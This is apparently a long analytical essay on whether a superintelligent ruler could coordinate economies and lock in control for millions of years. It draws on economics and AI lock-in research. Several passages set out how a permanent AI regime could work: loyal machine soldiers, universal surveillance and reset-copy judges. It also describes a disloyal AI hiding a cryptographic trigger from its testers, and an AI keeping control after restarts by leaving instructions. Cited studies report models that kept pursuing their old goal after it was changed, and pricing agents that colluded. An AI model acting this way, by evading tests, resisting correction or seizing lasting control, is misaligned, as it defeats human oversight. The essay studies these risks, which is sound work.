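*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a computer planner with markets in a simulated economy of 150 sectors and 140 firms. Each system's score reflected unmet needs, inequality, pollution, corruption and other failures, so lower was better. In the ten main tests, the planner averaged 0.10, an ordinary market 0.31 and a market with stronger trading and hedging 0.27. The planner also scored best when an automated adversary searched for the conditions that would hurt it most.

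Fernández Salguero explains that his design favoured the planner. The planner had data on how much of each input every sector needed, while the simulated firms made no use of that information. In a typical run, 41 per cent of sectors had no firms. He also fixed the planner's rights violations at zero in advance. He concludes that the simulation is a prototype for better tests and does not show that planning is superior.

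On the other side of the debate, *A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) formalizes Mises's question of whether some allocation of resources can achieve a given policy objective. It assumes human planners with the limits that Mises and Hayek described, and excludes beings without those limits, such as a deity. Its results would therefore apply to a superintelligent planner only insofar as the planner shared those limits.

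Fernández Salguero also tested whether firms would gain by lying to the planner, and in his simulation they lost. But he tested only one kind of exaggeration against one set of penalties, and he notes that firms might do better with other lies, or by lying together.

### When people have reason to hide the truth

Good monitoring would stop much of the fraud that Harrison describes. A machine that tracked every shipment would detect that 30 tonnes of steel had never left the plant. But it is much harder to observe how much the plant could have produced if its manager had tried.

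Suppose a factory has a quota of 100 and could make 120. If it makes 120, the planner may raise next year's quota to 120, so the manager makes 100 and hides the spare capacity. Soviet managers behaved like this, and economists call the problem the ratchet effect. The planner could promise to leave the quota alone, but no higher authority could make it keep the promise. This commitment problem is part of the reason the planner doesn't learn how much the factory can make.

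In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite calculated how much private information can reduce the gains from trade, even when a completely fair mediator handles the deal. In their example, a buyer's value for an item and a seller's cost of supplying it are each equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and each side knows only its own figure. They should trade whenever the value exceeds the cost, which would produce an average gain of 1/6 per pair, counting pairs who should not trade as zero.

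Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation of an item, no scheme can ensure that they trade whenever the buyer values it more, if both are free to refuse and nobody else puts in money. If each valuation is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best possible scheme produces an average gain of 9/64, which is 84 per cent of the full gain of 1/6.

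Buyers and sellers can gain by misreporting what an item is worth to them, as a simple auction shows. Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost each lie between $0 and $100, and both sides submit sealed offers. If the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. A buyer who offers a little less than the item is worth will pay less if the trade goes through, so buyers have a reason to underbid. In one equilibrium, buyers offer two-thirds of their value plus $8.33, and sellers ask for two-thirds of their cost plus $25. A buyer who values the item at $60 offers $48.33, while a seller with a cost of $45 asks for $55. They fail to trade, although both would have gained at any price between $45 and $60.

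With these offers, trade happens only if the value exceeds the cost by at least $25, or 1/4 on the original scale. The probability density of a gap *d* between value and cost is 1 − *d*, so the average gain is the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64. If every worthwhile trade happened, the integral would start from 0 and the average gain would be 1/6. The auction loses 44 per cent of the worthwhile trades but only 16 per cent of the gain, because the trades it loses are the least valuable.

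A more intelligent mediator could not improve on this, because it would still have to rely on what the two sides chose to reveal. But it could do better if it had money to spend, by charging the buyer whatever cost the seller reports and paying the seller whatever value the buyer reports. In the example, the buyer pays $45, the seller receives $60 and the mediator adds $15. Neither side can gain by lying on its own, because a lie can't improve the liar's price and might prevent a good trade. But the average subsidy is $16.67 per pair, as much as the trades are worth.

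A ruler could raise that money by charging every buyer and seller $8.33, whether or not they trade. Buyers who value the item at less than about $41 and sellers whose costs are above about $59 would then lose on average, so the ruler would have to force them to take part. Even then, a buyer and seller could collude. If the buyer claims a value of $100 and the seller claims a cost of $0, the ruler pays $100 for them to share. Soviet suppliers and customers similarly colluded by signing for steel that did not exist.

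The ruler could avoid all this if it could see the hidden figures, even roughly. If it knew that the buyer's value was above $60 and the seller's cost below $50, it could set a price of $55, which would suit both. An AI might learn this much from past behaviour. Whether it could would depend largely on how much people could hide from it, and on whether they would behave differently once they knew it was watching.

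The loss also shrinks quickly as the number of buyers and sellers grows, because each has less influence on the price. It matters most when a few parties bargain over something valuable, as states do over weapons or territory. States can also refuse any deal they dislike, so even a superintelligent mediator would face the loss that Myerson and Satterthwaite identified if it had no power over them. A ruler able to tax and compel them could avoid at least some of that loss.

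### Best for whom?

Even a planner with perfect information would have to decide what to aim for. Suppose three equally large groups disagree about how to use a river. The first prefers a power station, then irrigation, then a nature reserve. The second prefers irrigation, then the reserve, then the power station. The third prefers the reserve, then the power station, then irrigation. Two-thirds of people prefer the power station to irrigation, two-thirds prefer irrigation to the reserve, and two-thirds prefer the reserve to the power station, so whatever the planner chooses, a majority would rather have something else.

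The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble extends beyond majority voting. He considered rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking for the group, and he set four conditions. The rule should work whatever people's preferences are. If everybody prefers one option to another, the group should too. The group's ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. No single person's preferences should always decide the result. Arrow showed that no rule can meet all four conditions.

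Greater intelligence can't find a voting rule that Arrow proved impossible, but his theorem doesn't apply in every case. Majority voting works if people's preferences follow a simple pattern. For example, each person might favour a particular tax rate and like other rates less the further they are from it. The rules Arrow considered also ignore how strongly people feel. A superintelligence might measure that, but the measurements couldn't determine how to compare one person's loss with another's, or whether to maximize total welfare or put the worst off first.

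Shalizi describes the same difficulty in a planned economy, where somebody has to decide how many towels are worth one coat, and do the same for millions of other goods. A human dictator can't form preferences about all of them, so officials fill in the rest through habit, bargaining and favouritism. A superintelligent agent could set every relative value itself, which would remove the officials' discretion, but those values would still favour some people over others.

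Arrow's theorem is a smaller obstacle to solving coordination problems in the sense used here, because everyone involved prefers some other outcome they could reach together. In the ten-state pollution example, a ruler can see that cutting pollution is an improvement without having to balance conflicting preferences. Disagreement starts when there are several ways to improve on the present, such as different ways of sharing the cost.

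### Rules instead of plans

Bostrom suggests that a singleton might enforce only a few background conditions. Such a singleton would not have to plan an economy. He also warns against assuming that a singleton would have the usual faults of large human bureaucracies, such as rigidity and micromanagement, though some singletons might.

Enforcing a limit takes far less knowledge than deciding how everyone should meet it. Suppose two factories each emit a tonne of pollution, and a ruler wants to halve the total. One factory could eliminate its tonne for $10 and the other for $50, but the ruler doesn't know which is which. If the ruler orders each factory to cut its pollution by half, and half the cut costs half as much, the total cost is $30. If the ruler instead sells a single permit to emit one tonne, the factory facing the $50 cost will outbid the other, which will then eliminate its tonne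 for $10.

The ruler never has to learn either factory's costs, because the permit price coordinates the factories' decisions in the way Hayek described. But the ruler does have to measure emissions well enough for its penalties to deter cheating. It also has to choose the limit, which means weighing the harm from pollution against the cost of preventing it.

Some background rules would require much more knowledge than this. Missile silos and large data centres are hard to hide, but a vaccine laboratory may have most of the equipment and skills needed to make a dangerous virus. To enforce a ban on making such viruses, a ruler would have to know what people were doing inside every suitable laboratory, even if it left the rest of the economy alone.

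## Could its control last?

Half of the large states that Taagepera studied kept most of their territory for less than 130 years. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution run by machines could last for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. They define lock-in as an event, such as human extinction, after which an important feature of the long-run future becomes far less open. They are most concerned with the lock-in of values, after which nobody with power is likely to adopt very different ones.

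The argument is only about what people could build. It assumes AI that can do every job at least as well and as cheaply as any human, but it does not require superintelligence. It also assumes that someone has solved the alignment problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Finally, the institution has to start out dominant, for instance because most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create it. Someone who doubts that any agent could seize a decisive strategic advantage can therefore still accept the argument.

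| Step in the argument | Cause of past collapse that it addresses |
|---|---|
| Store the goal without loss | Successors who want something different |
| Keep copies in many places | Assassinations, accidents and natural disasters |
| Check decisions against reset versions of the original | New ideas and technologies that change values |
| Give every essential job to loyal machines | Coups and defections by insiders |
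| Watch possible rivals | Popular uprisings and new foreign powers |

### Storing a goal

Writing preserves goals to some extent, but nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a technology they never imagined. An institution with advanced AI could store a whole mind to answer such questions, perhaps a working simulation of a human brain or an AI that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders. William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

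Computers store a mind as bits, each of which is a 0 or a 1 and can flip by accident. Suppose each copy of a bit has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. If the institution keeps three copies and goes by the majority, it gets the bit wrong only when at least two copies are wrong. The chance of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 per cent. With five copies, the chance falls to about 0.001 per cent. Each further pair of copies makes an error roughly 30 times less likely.

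Somebody also has to repair the copies. If the 1 per cent is a yearly risk and nobody makes repairs, each copy of a bit has a 43 per cent chance of being wrong after a century, and the majority of 27 copies has about a 25 per cent chance. But if the institution compares the copies every year and corrects any that disagree with the majority, 27 copies give a trillion bits a 99.8 per cent chance of all surviving a million years. Real hardware has a far lower error rate than 1 per cent a year, and engineers have more efficient ways to protect data than plain repetition.

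These figures assume that an error in one copy does not make an error in another more likely. That is reasonable for stray bit flips. Keeping the copies on different continents also prevents a single fire or earthquake from damaging them all, but it does not protect against a flaw in their shared design. Suppose a tenth of the 1 per cent comes from such a flaw, which makes every copy wrong at once. A majority of five is then wrong about 0.1 per cent of the time, a hundred times as often as before, and using a million copies would not reduce the rate below 0.1 per cent.

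### Keeping the machines loyal

A mind that never learned would rule poorly, so the machines that do the daily work have to learn. Learning may cause value drift, an unintended change over time in the goals an agent or institution pursues. To limit it, Finnveden and colleagues would preserve the original mind as a judge. When an important question arose, the institution would start a fresh copy, tell it only what it needed to know and ask for a ruling. Because the order of the arguments might affect a ruling, the institution would brief several copies differently and compare their answers.

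The judges could also help detect drift in more experienced machines. Suppose a fresh copy heard an accurate summary of what an experienced machine wanted, and was sure this broke a rule that the fresh copy had never wanted broken. The institution would then have good reason to reset the experienced machine. Other copies would supervise engineers and researchers without going as deeply into their work, which should leave the supervisors less exposed to anything that might change their minds.

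Soldiers, police and power-station operators would all be loyal machines, so nobody could bring down the institution by going on strike or refusing to shoot. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think permanent loyalty would be much easier to get from AI than from people. Simulated human rulers would be less suitable for these jobs. In a Forethought essay, MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself, but *AGI and Lock-in* points out that each copy might put its own happiness first.

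The institution would test its machines in simulated crises, but some tests are impossible to set up. Multiplying two enormous prime numbers is easy, while recovering them from the product can be practically impossible. A disloyal machine could therefore behave well until somebody showed it the two prime factors of a particular number. The testers could not find those factors, so they would have to discover the plan by examining the machine's internal workings. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for this could eventually build AI transparent enough for testers to find such plans.

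### Judges that make the same mistakes

*AGI and Lock-in* also proposes majority votes among AI systems, but only to guard against drift that is effectively random. Current models' errors are often far from random. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) measured how often language models misjudged a teammate's hidden characteristics. Claude Opus 5.5 made fewer mistakes than the weaker GPT-5.4-mini, but its copies shared most of them. When it had evidence to go on, Opus was wrong 11 per cent of the time, and three observers using it were all wrong 9 per cent of the time. Had their errors been independent, all three would have been wrong only about 0.15 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32 per cent of the time, and three observers using it were all wrong 16 per cent of the time.

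A mixture of models may not solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or basic design. An institution that chose its judges for accuracy and built them all itself would therefore have more overlap in their errors.

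Whether shared errors do harm depends on how the checks are arranged. We can apply a calculation by Beaumaster and Schrater to two guards, each with a 20 per cent chance of failing. If an intruder has to get past both, he succeeds 4 per cent of the time when their failures are independent and 20 per cent when they are fully shared. If he needs to get past only one, the figures are 36 per cent and 20 per cent, so shared failures are better. Judges and supervisors who check each other are like the guards in the first case, so shared errors would weaken them.

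These tests measured mistaken beliefs, not disloyalty. But an argument that persuaded one judge to abandon its goal might well persuade an identical judge, even if the second received the evidence in a different order.

### Can an agent learn without changing its goals?

Error correction ensures that a program runs as written, but it cannot prevent the program's goals from changing as it learns. A machine told to preserve democracy has to decide what counts as democracy, and its understanding might change as it learns more. Finnveden and colleagues hope that developers can keep an AI's goals separate from the rest of its thinking, but they acknowledge that human values don't seem to be separate in this way.

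Even a fresh judge could inherit drift from its briefing. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to maximize profits in a simulated stock market, then pressed them to favour low emissions instead. All the models except the old GPT-4o-mini kept to their goal for 30 steps. But when some of the same models took over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted, they continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Briefing the judge with a short summary might be safer than giving it the full record, but whoever wrote the summary could pass on their own drift.

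Robin Hanson doubts that immortality would keep a machine's values stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he points out that firms, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, yet their values often change greatly. He adds that software is also immortal but "consistently rots". (A program can stop working even if its code is unchanged, because the systems around it have changed.) In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he sees no reason to expect digital minds to have very different natural rates of drift if they inherit something like our culture.

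The firms and nations in Hanson's comparison could not restart their founders and ask them whether they still approved. *AGI and Lock-in* relies on resets and tests as well as immortality, so his examples are only moderate evidence against it. His point about software is harder to answer, because a judge whose memory was intact could still give foolish rulings about a world that had changed beyond its understanding.

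Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require a superintelligence to protect its goals, even though it would achieve them less well if it stopped pursuing them. Suppose that on Monday a machine's goal is to plant trees, and on Tuesday it replaces that goal with building dams. If it plants trees on Monday and builds dams on Tuesday, it never neglects a goal it has at the time. One reply is that on Monday the machine could foresee the change and, by preventing it, get many more trees planted. Even if Southan and colleagues are right, a machine's builders could make it want to keep its goals.

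An institution determined to prevent drift could ban philosophy, or stop technological progress altogether so that its judges never met an unfamiliar case. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilization could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so while stagnating completely. But a civilization that stopped progressing too early might never learn how to leave the planet.

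### Watching everyone else

In the most extreme kind of surveillance that Finnveden and colleagues consider, a separate loyal AI would watch each person. In 2022, renting computing power roughly equal to or greater than a human brain's cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times what the world produced. But computing has become between 6 and 300 times cheaper per decade. Another decade at those rates would reduce the bill to between $2.3 trillion, about 2 per cent of world output in 2022, and $117 trillion, which is still more than the world produced that year.

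Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution could probably keep its power mainly by stopping people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival army, and from leaving to settle parts of space outside its control. They are least sure about computer security. A government that runs everything on similar machines might be vulnerable to a single attack that would do only local damage in a less centralized world.

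Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), also thinks technology could remove most of the reasons societies change, including ageing, the replacement of one generation by the next, and governments' inability to see what their subjects are doing. Lock-in is part of his case that this may be the most important century in history, but he calls it a weak point and says he is "far from confident" about it.

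Karnofsky's main doubt is about competition. Even if a government completely controls its own society, another government can still attack it. He suggests that competition might end if the first developer of advanced AI got far ahead, if the great powers divided up space between them, or if settlements in space proved much easier to defend than to attack. Otherwise, the most ambitious and aggressive societies might spread at the expense of the rest, as in Hanson's model of colonists racing to settle space. A singleton would face such competition only if it split or met another civilization.

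Some other causes of past collapse would remain. Even loyal machines could all give their ruler the same mistaken report. *AGI and Lock-in* answers worries about the size of a world government by pointing to China, which governs nearly a fifth of humanity. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks such a large administration could not function at all, but it has little bearing on Tainter's concern that the burden of complexity builds up over centuries. A loyal machine government could also ruin its own rivers and farmland, as Soviet planners did around the Aral Sea.

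Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about storage and defence solid, and are somewhat less certain about alignment and value drift. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they can't rule out every source of drift. Leaving aliens aside, they think a society that is stable for a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible, and at least plausible, which they define as a probability of 20 per cent or more.

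### From ten years to a million

An institution would not need all these protections at the start. MacAskill's Forethought essay describes a world government that can secure its power for 10 years. It uses those years to secure the next 20, then those 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Seventeen such periods add up to more than a million years. If the government had a 95 per cent chance of surviving each one, it would have a 42 per cent chance of surviving all 17. If its risk of falling started at 5 per cent but halved with every period, it would have about a 90 per cent chance of never falling. Past states did not become safer in this way. Its long-term survival therefore depends on whether it could keep finding and removing dangers faster than new ones appeared.

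Karnofsky and *AGI and Lock-in* both argue that lock-in becomes more likely as time passes, because a society that rejects it can still choose it later, and may then be unable to reverse that choice. Even a 1 per cent chance of choosing it each century would add up to 99 per cent within 50,000 years. But the chance could fall if a society made lock-in harder to choose, for example by dividing power so that nobody could impose it.

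### Limits set by space and physics

The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that there is about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a natural disaster will permanently destroy civilization this century. If the risk stayed the same every century, civilization would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving natural disasters for a million years. Machines should survive such disasters better than people. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten the whole world mainly by filling the sky with dust, and machines could run on nuclear power until it cleared.

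The changing sun will end complex life on Earth in one or two billion years, and will probably swallow the planet several billion years later. To outlast the Earth, an institution would have to move to other stars. A message takes more than four years to reach the nearest star and about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so a central judge could not supervise distant colonies. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that each colony carry its own copies of the institution's goal and fixed rules for settling differences when colonies meet.

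Spreading out protects an institution from local disasters, but it also creates more opportunities for drift. Suppose each of 1,000 colonies has a one-in-a-million chance per century of permanently changing its goals. After a million years, about ten would have changed, and the chance that none had is less than 1 in 20,000. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, as MacAskill thinks they may be, a colony that changed could not conquer the others, but they could not force it to comply, so the original institution would no longer control everything within its reach.

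Aliens could be more powerful than the institution when the two first met. Hanson expects competition from them in roughly a billion years, and the models cited in *AGI and Lock-in* also put first contact billions of years away. Aliens are therefore little obstacle to control lasting a million years, but a serious obstacle to control lasting a trillion. By about 150 billion years from now, the expansion of space will have put all but a few dozen galaxies out of reach. If the institution controlled all the galaxies still within its reach at that point, it would never meet an outside rival.

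Some threats may be unavoidable. *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) defines an inevitable threat as one that destroys an agency whatever it does. Possible examples are the heat death of the universe, when no usable energy remains; a "Big Rip", in which accelerating expansion tears everything apart; and vacuum decay, in which a bubble of altered physics spreads at the speed of light and arrives without warning. Bostrom's 2005 definition requires a singleton to be able to prevent "any threats" to its existence, so if even one inevitable threat exists, nothing could be a singleton. The easiest repair is to count only threats that some possible agency could prevent. Singletons would then be possible, though physics would limit how long they could last.

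### Lasting control and good control

The same methods would preserve a ban on terrible weapons, compulsory reverence for one religion or a dictator's grudges. Error correction would also preserve any mistake the founders had made. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill argued against trying to lock in today's best guesses forever, because they may contain errors that nobody can see yet.

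Suppose the founders have an 80 per cent chance of choosing the right rule on some important matter. If they lock it in, it has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong forever. Suppose instead that their successors review it every century, with a 50 per cent chance of correcting a wrong rule and a 1 per cent chance of spoiling a right one. In the long run, the rule will be wrong only about 2 per cent of the time. Review does better than lock-in in the long run if it is more than four times as likely to correct a wrong rule as to spoil a right one. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a good institution might resist every source of change except a few that it endorsed, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

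That would require machines that accept correction, and stable goals can make correction harder. Partway through one test, Menon and colleagues changed an agent's official goal from raising profits to cutting emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits. A version of Sonnet 4.5 that reasoned at length before acting usually switched to the new goal.

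Values might also become fixed without anyone seizing power. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled how a population's norms change when people use AI often. They warn of value lock-in when alignment does not adapt to those changes. An AI trained on the opinions of 1950 and consulted by everyone since might have slowed many changes that people now welcome. But an AI that followed every change in opinion would offer no protection when opinion changed for the worse.

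A lasting dictatorship might hide its mistakes especially well. MacAskill expects that the rulers of such a state could design new citizens, digital or biological, to approve of it. The rulers would hear no complaints because these citizens would have none, however badly the state treated them, whereas people under Stalin were afraid to speak. MacAskill also thinks that people who fight their way to absolute power are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic.

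MacAskill has proposed a long period of reflection before humanity settles on any values, which would need institutions strong enough to hold back competition in the meantime. Hanson replies that a power that strong might itself fix values permanently, probably much faster than competition would.

Formation Research, a group that studies how to prevent harmful lock-in, proposes making AI systems less durable. Developers could add small random errors to an AI's internal settings while it runs, restart it regularly or design it to stop working after a certain time. The errors would also make the AI worse at useful work, and a ruling AI might keep control after a restart by leaving instructions for its next version. The group has roughly human-level AI in mind, because a more sophisticated system might be able to remove its own time limit.

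## Do these problems need a single ruler, and what would be lost under one?

A regime that could last a million years could also keep its faults that long. Bostrom thinks that intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, but his 2005 essay also gives a case against one. If a singleton turns bad, a whole civilization turns bad with it, whereas a bad state governs only part of the world.

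Other states also limit how much harm a bad state does, and for how long. In Bostrom's account, they may outcompete it, invade it, take in its emigrants, or develop technologies that eventually reach it. Their success may also inspire its people to reform it or revolt. More than 2.5 million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and many of those who stayed could watch West German television. People under a bad singleton would have nowhere to go and no better-run country to compare it with.

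### Kant, Caplan and the fear of a world state

Immanuel Kant thought that independent neighbouring countries are in a state of war unless a federation keeps them from fighting, but he still preferred separate countries to a world monarchy. In the *First Supplement of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, part of an essay he published in 1795, he argued that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a world monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. Even while it lasted, its peace would come from making everyone weak. Kant hoped instead for peace through a balance between strong, competing states, helped by their interest in trade.

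Kant's point about territory applies less to a machine than to a king. If its copies shared one aim, a superintelligent agent might enforce a law equally well everywhere. That would prevent the anarchy Kant predicted but not the despotism, which might then last longer. Trade is a less reliable protection against war than Kant hoped, since Britain and Germany were important trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

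Bryan Caplan feared a totalitarian world government. In a 2008 Econlib post, he gave a 5 per cent chance that one would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand, though he acknowledged the guesswork involved. In 2005, also on Econlib, he had named two main dangers: any technology that helps solve the problem of succession, and any political movement towards world government. A superintelligent world ruler would present both dangers at once.

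Caplan also warned that exaggerated fears of other disasters might persuade people to accept a world government, which could be the greater threat. Whether he is right depends on how serious those disasters are. Of the risks in the book he had contributed to, only nuclear war made him hesitate. Someone who thinks advanced AI or new weapons are much more dangerous could share his fear of totalitarianism and still want a world government.

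Ilya Somin, writing for the Cato Institute, supports globalization but opposes world government, partly because people harmed by its policies could not "vote with their feet". He also expects it to worsen voters' ignorance of what their government does. Herb Kahler, a reader of Caplan's earlier post, was more hopeful about a planned, democratic world federation. He argued that a would-be dictator would have no foreign enemy to justify emergency powers. But a dictator can also cite enemies at home, such as a minority or a supposed conspiracy.

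### One ruler or five states

Suppose a world ruler has a 20 per cent chance of turning bad, and that each of five independent states has the same chance. If the states are the same size, on average one person in five lives under a bad government in either world. But the chance that all five states turn bad is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 per cent. A world of five states will therefore almost always have at least one good government that people can flee to and other states can copy.

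However, the five states might destroy one another in a war. If that would be as bad as a permanently bad ruler, the five states are safer as long as the chance of war is below about 20 per cent. If a bad ruler would be only half as bad as the war, the chance of war has to be below about 10 per cent.

The length of time also matters, because a ruler whose goals never changed would face its 20 per cent risk only once, at the start, while the risk of war returns every century. The table shows the chance that five states have come to ruin, either because they all turned bad at the start or because of a war.

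| Risk of a ruinous war per century | After 100 years | After 500 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 41.0% | 65.1% |

At 1 per cent a century, five states are still safer than one ruler after 1,000 years, but at 10 per cent they become more dangerous than one ruler during the third century.

These figures favour the ruler by assuming that it ends war completely and can turn bad only at the start. If it faced the 20 per cent risk again every century, it would have only an 11 per cent chance of still being good after 1,000 years. The figures also favour the five states by treating their failures as independent. If all five relied on the same AI model, a single flaw could turn them all bad. Even a 2 per cent chance of such a flaw would be about 60 times the 0.03 per cent above.

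### Variety under one ruler

Bostrom answers his own objection by suggesting that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies and regions. If one region adopted a ruinous economic policy, its people could move to another region or copy what had worked elsewhere. Such a singleton might even protect the freedom to move better than independent states do. Today a government can stop its people from leaving, and other countries can refuse to let them in, but a singleton could guarantee everyone the right to move.

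This would protect people better from honest mistakes than from a ruler that had turned bad. An independent state can resist a bad neighbour or find allies against it, but a region would keep its freedom only as long as the ruler allowed it. The founders might build respect for the regions into the ruler's permanent goals, but then any mistake in the wording would be permanent too.

Bostrom also says that some kinds of singleton would add layers of bureaucracy, which might outweigh the gains from coordination. Creating one by force could start a war if other powers were strong enough to resist. He adds that trying to prevent one could also be dangerous in some situations.

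### Stopping a fight without settling it

A ruler can end a conflict without producing a result that both sides prefer to fighting. In Fearon's example, two states are dividing $100, and each could expect $30 from a war. A ruler who forbids war saves them the $40 it would have cost, but still has to divide the money. If the ruler awards $80 to one state and $20 to the other, the second gets less than the $30 it could expect from fighting.

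Without a ruler, neither state has to accept less than $30, because it can fight instead. A ruler strong enough to prevent war would remove this protection, and each state would get whatever the ruler decided.

Even a fair-minded ruler would have to choose between a 65–35 split and a 35–65 split. Both states would prefer either split to war, but each split favours a different side. Greater intelligence might help the ruler find more options, such as trading territory for water rights, but someone would still have to choose among them. Arrow's theorem limits how far voting can settle that choice.

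Rakshit Trivedi, Natasha Jaques and colleagues argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that people also need a say in such decisions. Open procedures let them contribute what they know, challenge the outcome and demand reasons. If people come to see an arrangement as illegitimate, they resist it or withdraw, and coordination breaks down.

### Can one agent be built to cooperate?

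In the same paper, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a society settles on one of several possible stable outcomes, preferably a good one. On this view, cooperation arises among many intelligences, and developers cannot build it into a single intelligence.

Trivedi and colleagues imagine competing AI systems that reserve tables at restaurants. The systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users, and the restaurants' own AI responds by overbooking. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables and hundreds of people are unable to dine, although every system did what its developers asked. They add that greater capability can make this worse, because the more aggressively a system exploits other people's habits, the faster those people change them.

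Trivedi and colleagues see three obstacles to a superintelligence predicting how everyone would respond. A powerful new system creates situations for which no past data exist. People may change their behaviour because they know the system is predicting it. And the possible combinations of responses are too numerous to model. They also argue that even perfect prediction would not make a decision legitimate.

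These obstacles matter less to a ruler with overwhelming power. It could watch the results of its policies and correct them, as governments do now, so it would not have to predict everything. A ruler served by loyal machines might also survive without anyone's consent. People could then object that its rule was illegitimate, but that would not be a reason to expect it to fail. The argument also depends partly on its definition. A process that requires many participants cannot take place inside one agent, but a single agent might still stop the ten states from polluting.

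Trivedi and colleagues also consider the objection that one well-aligned system would be safer than a poorly understood collection of them. They think this comparison is unfair, because the single system would still have to operate among people, institutions and other algorithms. If its goals were slightly wrong, nothing else could correct it. But they accept that having many agents does not guarantee safety. AI pricing agents, for example, have settled on high prices without anyone telling them to.

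### Better inspectors

One alternative to a ruler is a treaty that the parties can check. In the pollution example, if AI raised the chance of detecting cheating from one in ten to nine in ten, a fine of 3.4 would be enough to deter it, instead of one above 30.

With quick detection, the states might need no fine at all. Suppose they all cut pollution every year, but give up for good once they discover that one of them has cheated. Each state gains 6 a year while the treaty works. A cheat gains 9 a year until the others find out, then nothing. If every state values each year's gain at a fraction *δ* of the year before, and it takes *k* years to discover cheating, then honesty pays if

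*δ*^*k* ≥ 1/3.

To keep to the treaty, a state has to value next year's gain at only a third of this year's if the others would discover cheating within a year. If discovery would take ten years, the figure rises to about 90 per cent. *The Tragedy of Productivity* derives a condition of this general kind for repeated dealings. The states also have to believe that cheating would really end the treaty, and they might doubt this because everyone would be tempted to forgive the cheat and start again.

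Inspection can fail because states have secrets to protect, as Stalin's government did in 1946. An AI inspector might avoid this problem by examining everything, reporting only whether the state had kept to the treaty, and then erasing its own memory. Each side would have to be sure that the inspector had no hidden loyalty to the other, and tests alone might not establish this.

A trusted inspector would be enough in a stag hunt, but not when a state could gain a decisive strategic advantage by cheating once. The states would then need something that could stop the cheating, not just expose it.

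### An AI that both sides build

*AGI and Lock-in* speculates that parties with different values could jointly design an AI to represent a compromise between them, and give it enough power, perhaps including weapons, to enforce that compromise.

Such an AI could avert the preventive war in the earlier example, where the rising state cannot commit to keeping an equal split. If the AI enforced the split, the declining state would get $500 over the ten years, more than the $480 it could expect from attacking.

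The AI would have to be stronger than the rising state, even after that state had finished growing. Each side would also have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the AI. No agreement covers every situation, so the AI would sometimes have to decide what the two sides would have wanted, which would give it some of a ruler's discretion.

Finnveden and colleagues note that central enforcement of international agreements takes a lot of resources to set up, but that once it exists, making a society much more stable might take little extra. Setting up a body to enforce a treaty could therefore be the first step towards locking in much more than the treaty.

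A weaker arrangement is a mediator that acts only for parties who choose to use it. Ostrom's two herders each earn 10 if both limit their herds and nothing if neither does. Suppose they can let a mediator decide for them. It limits both herds if both herders sign up, but if only one does, it grazes as many of that herder's animals as it can. So if one herder signs up, the other does better to sign up too, earning 10 instead of at most nothing.

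A mediator could also make a threat believable, such as the nine states' threat to abandon the pollution treaty unless the tenth joins. A program that the nine could not override would carry out the threat if the tenth refused. But one stubborn or confused government could then leave all ten without a treaty.

*AI Mediators* (2026) argues that developers and regulators should use such ideas from economics when designing AI agents. It illustrates several forms of mediation with simple examples, then applies mediation to bargaining agents, using data from interactions between language models.

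### Cheap bargaining

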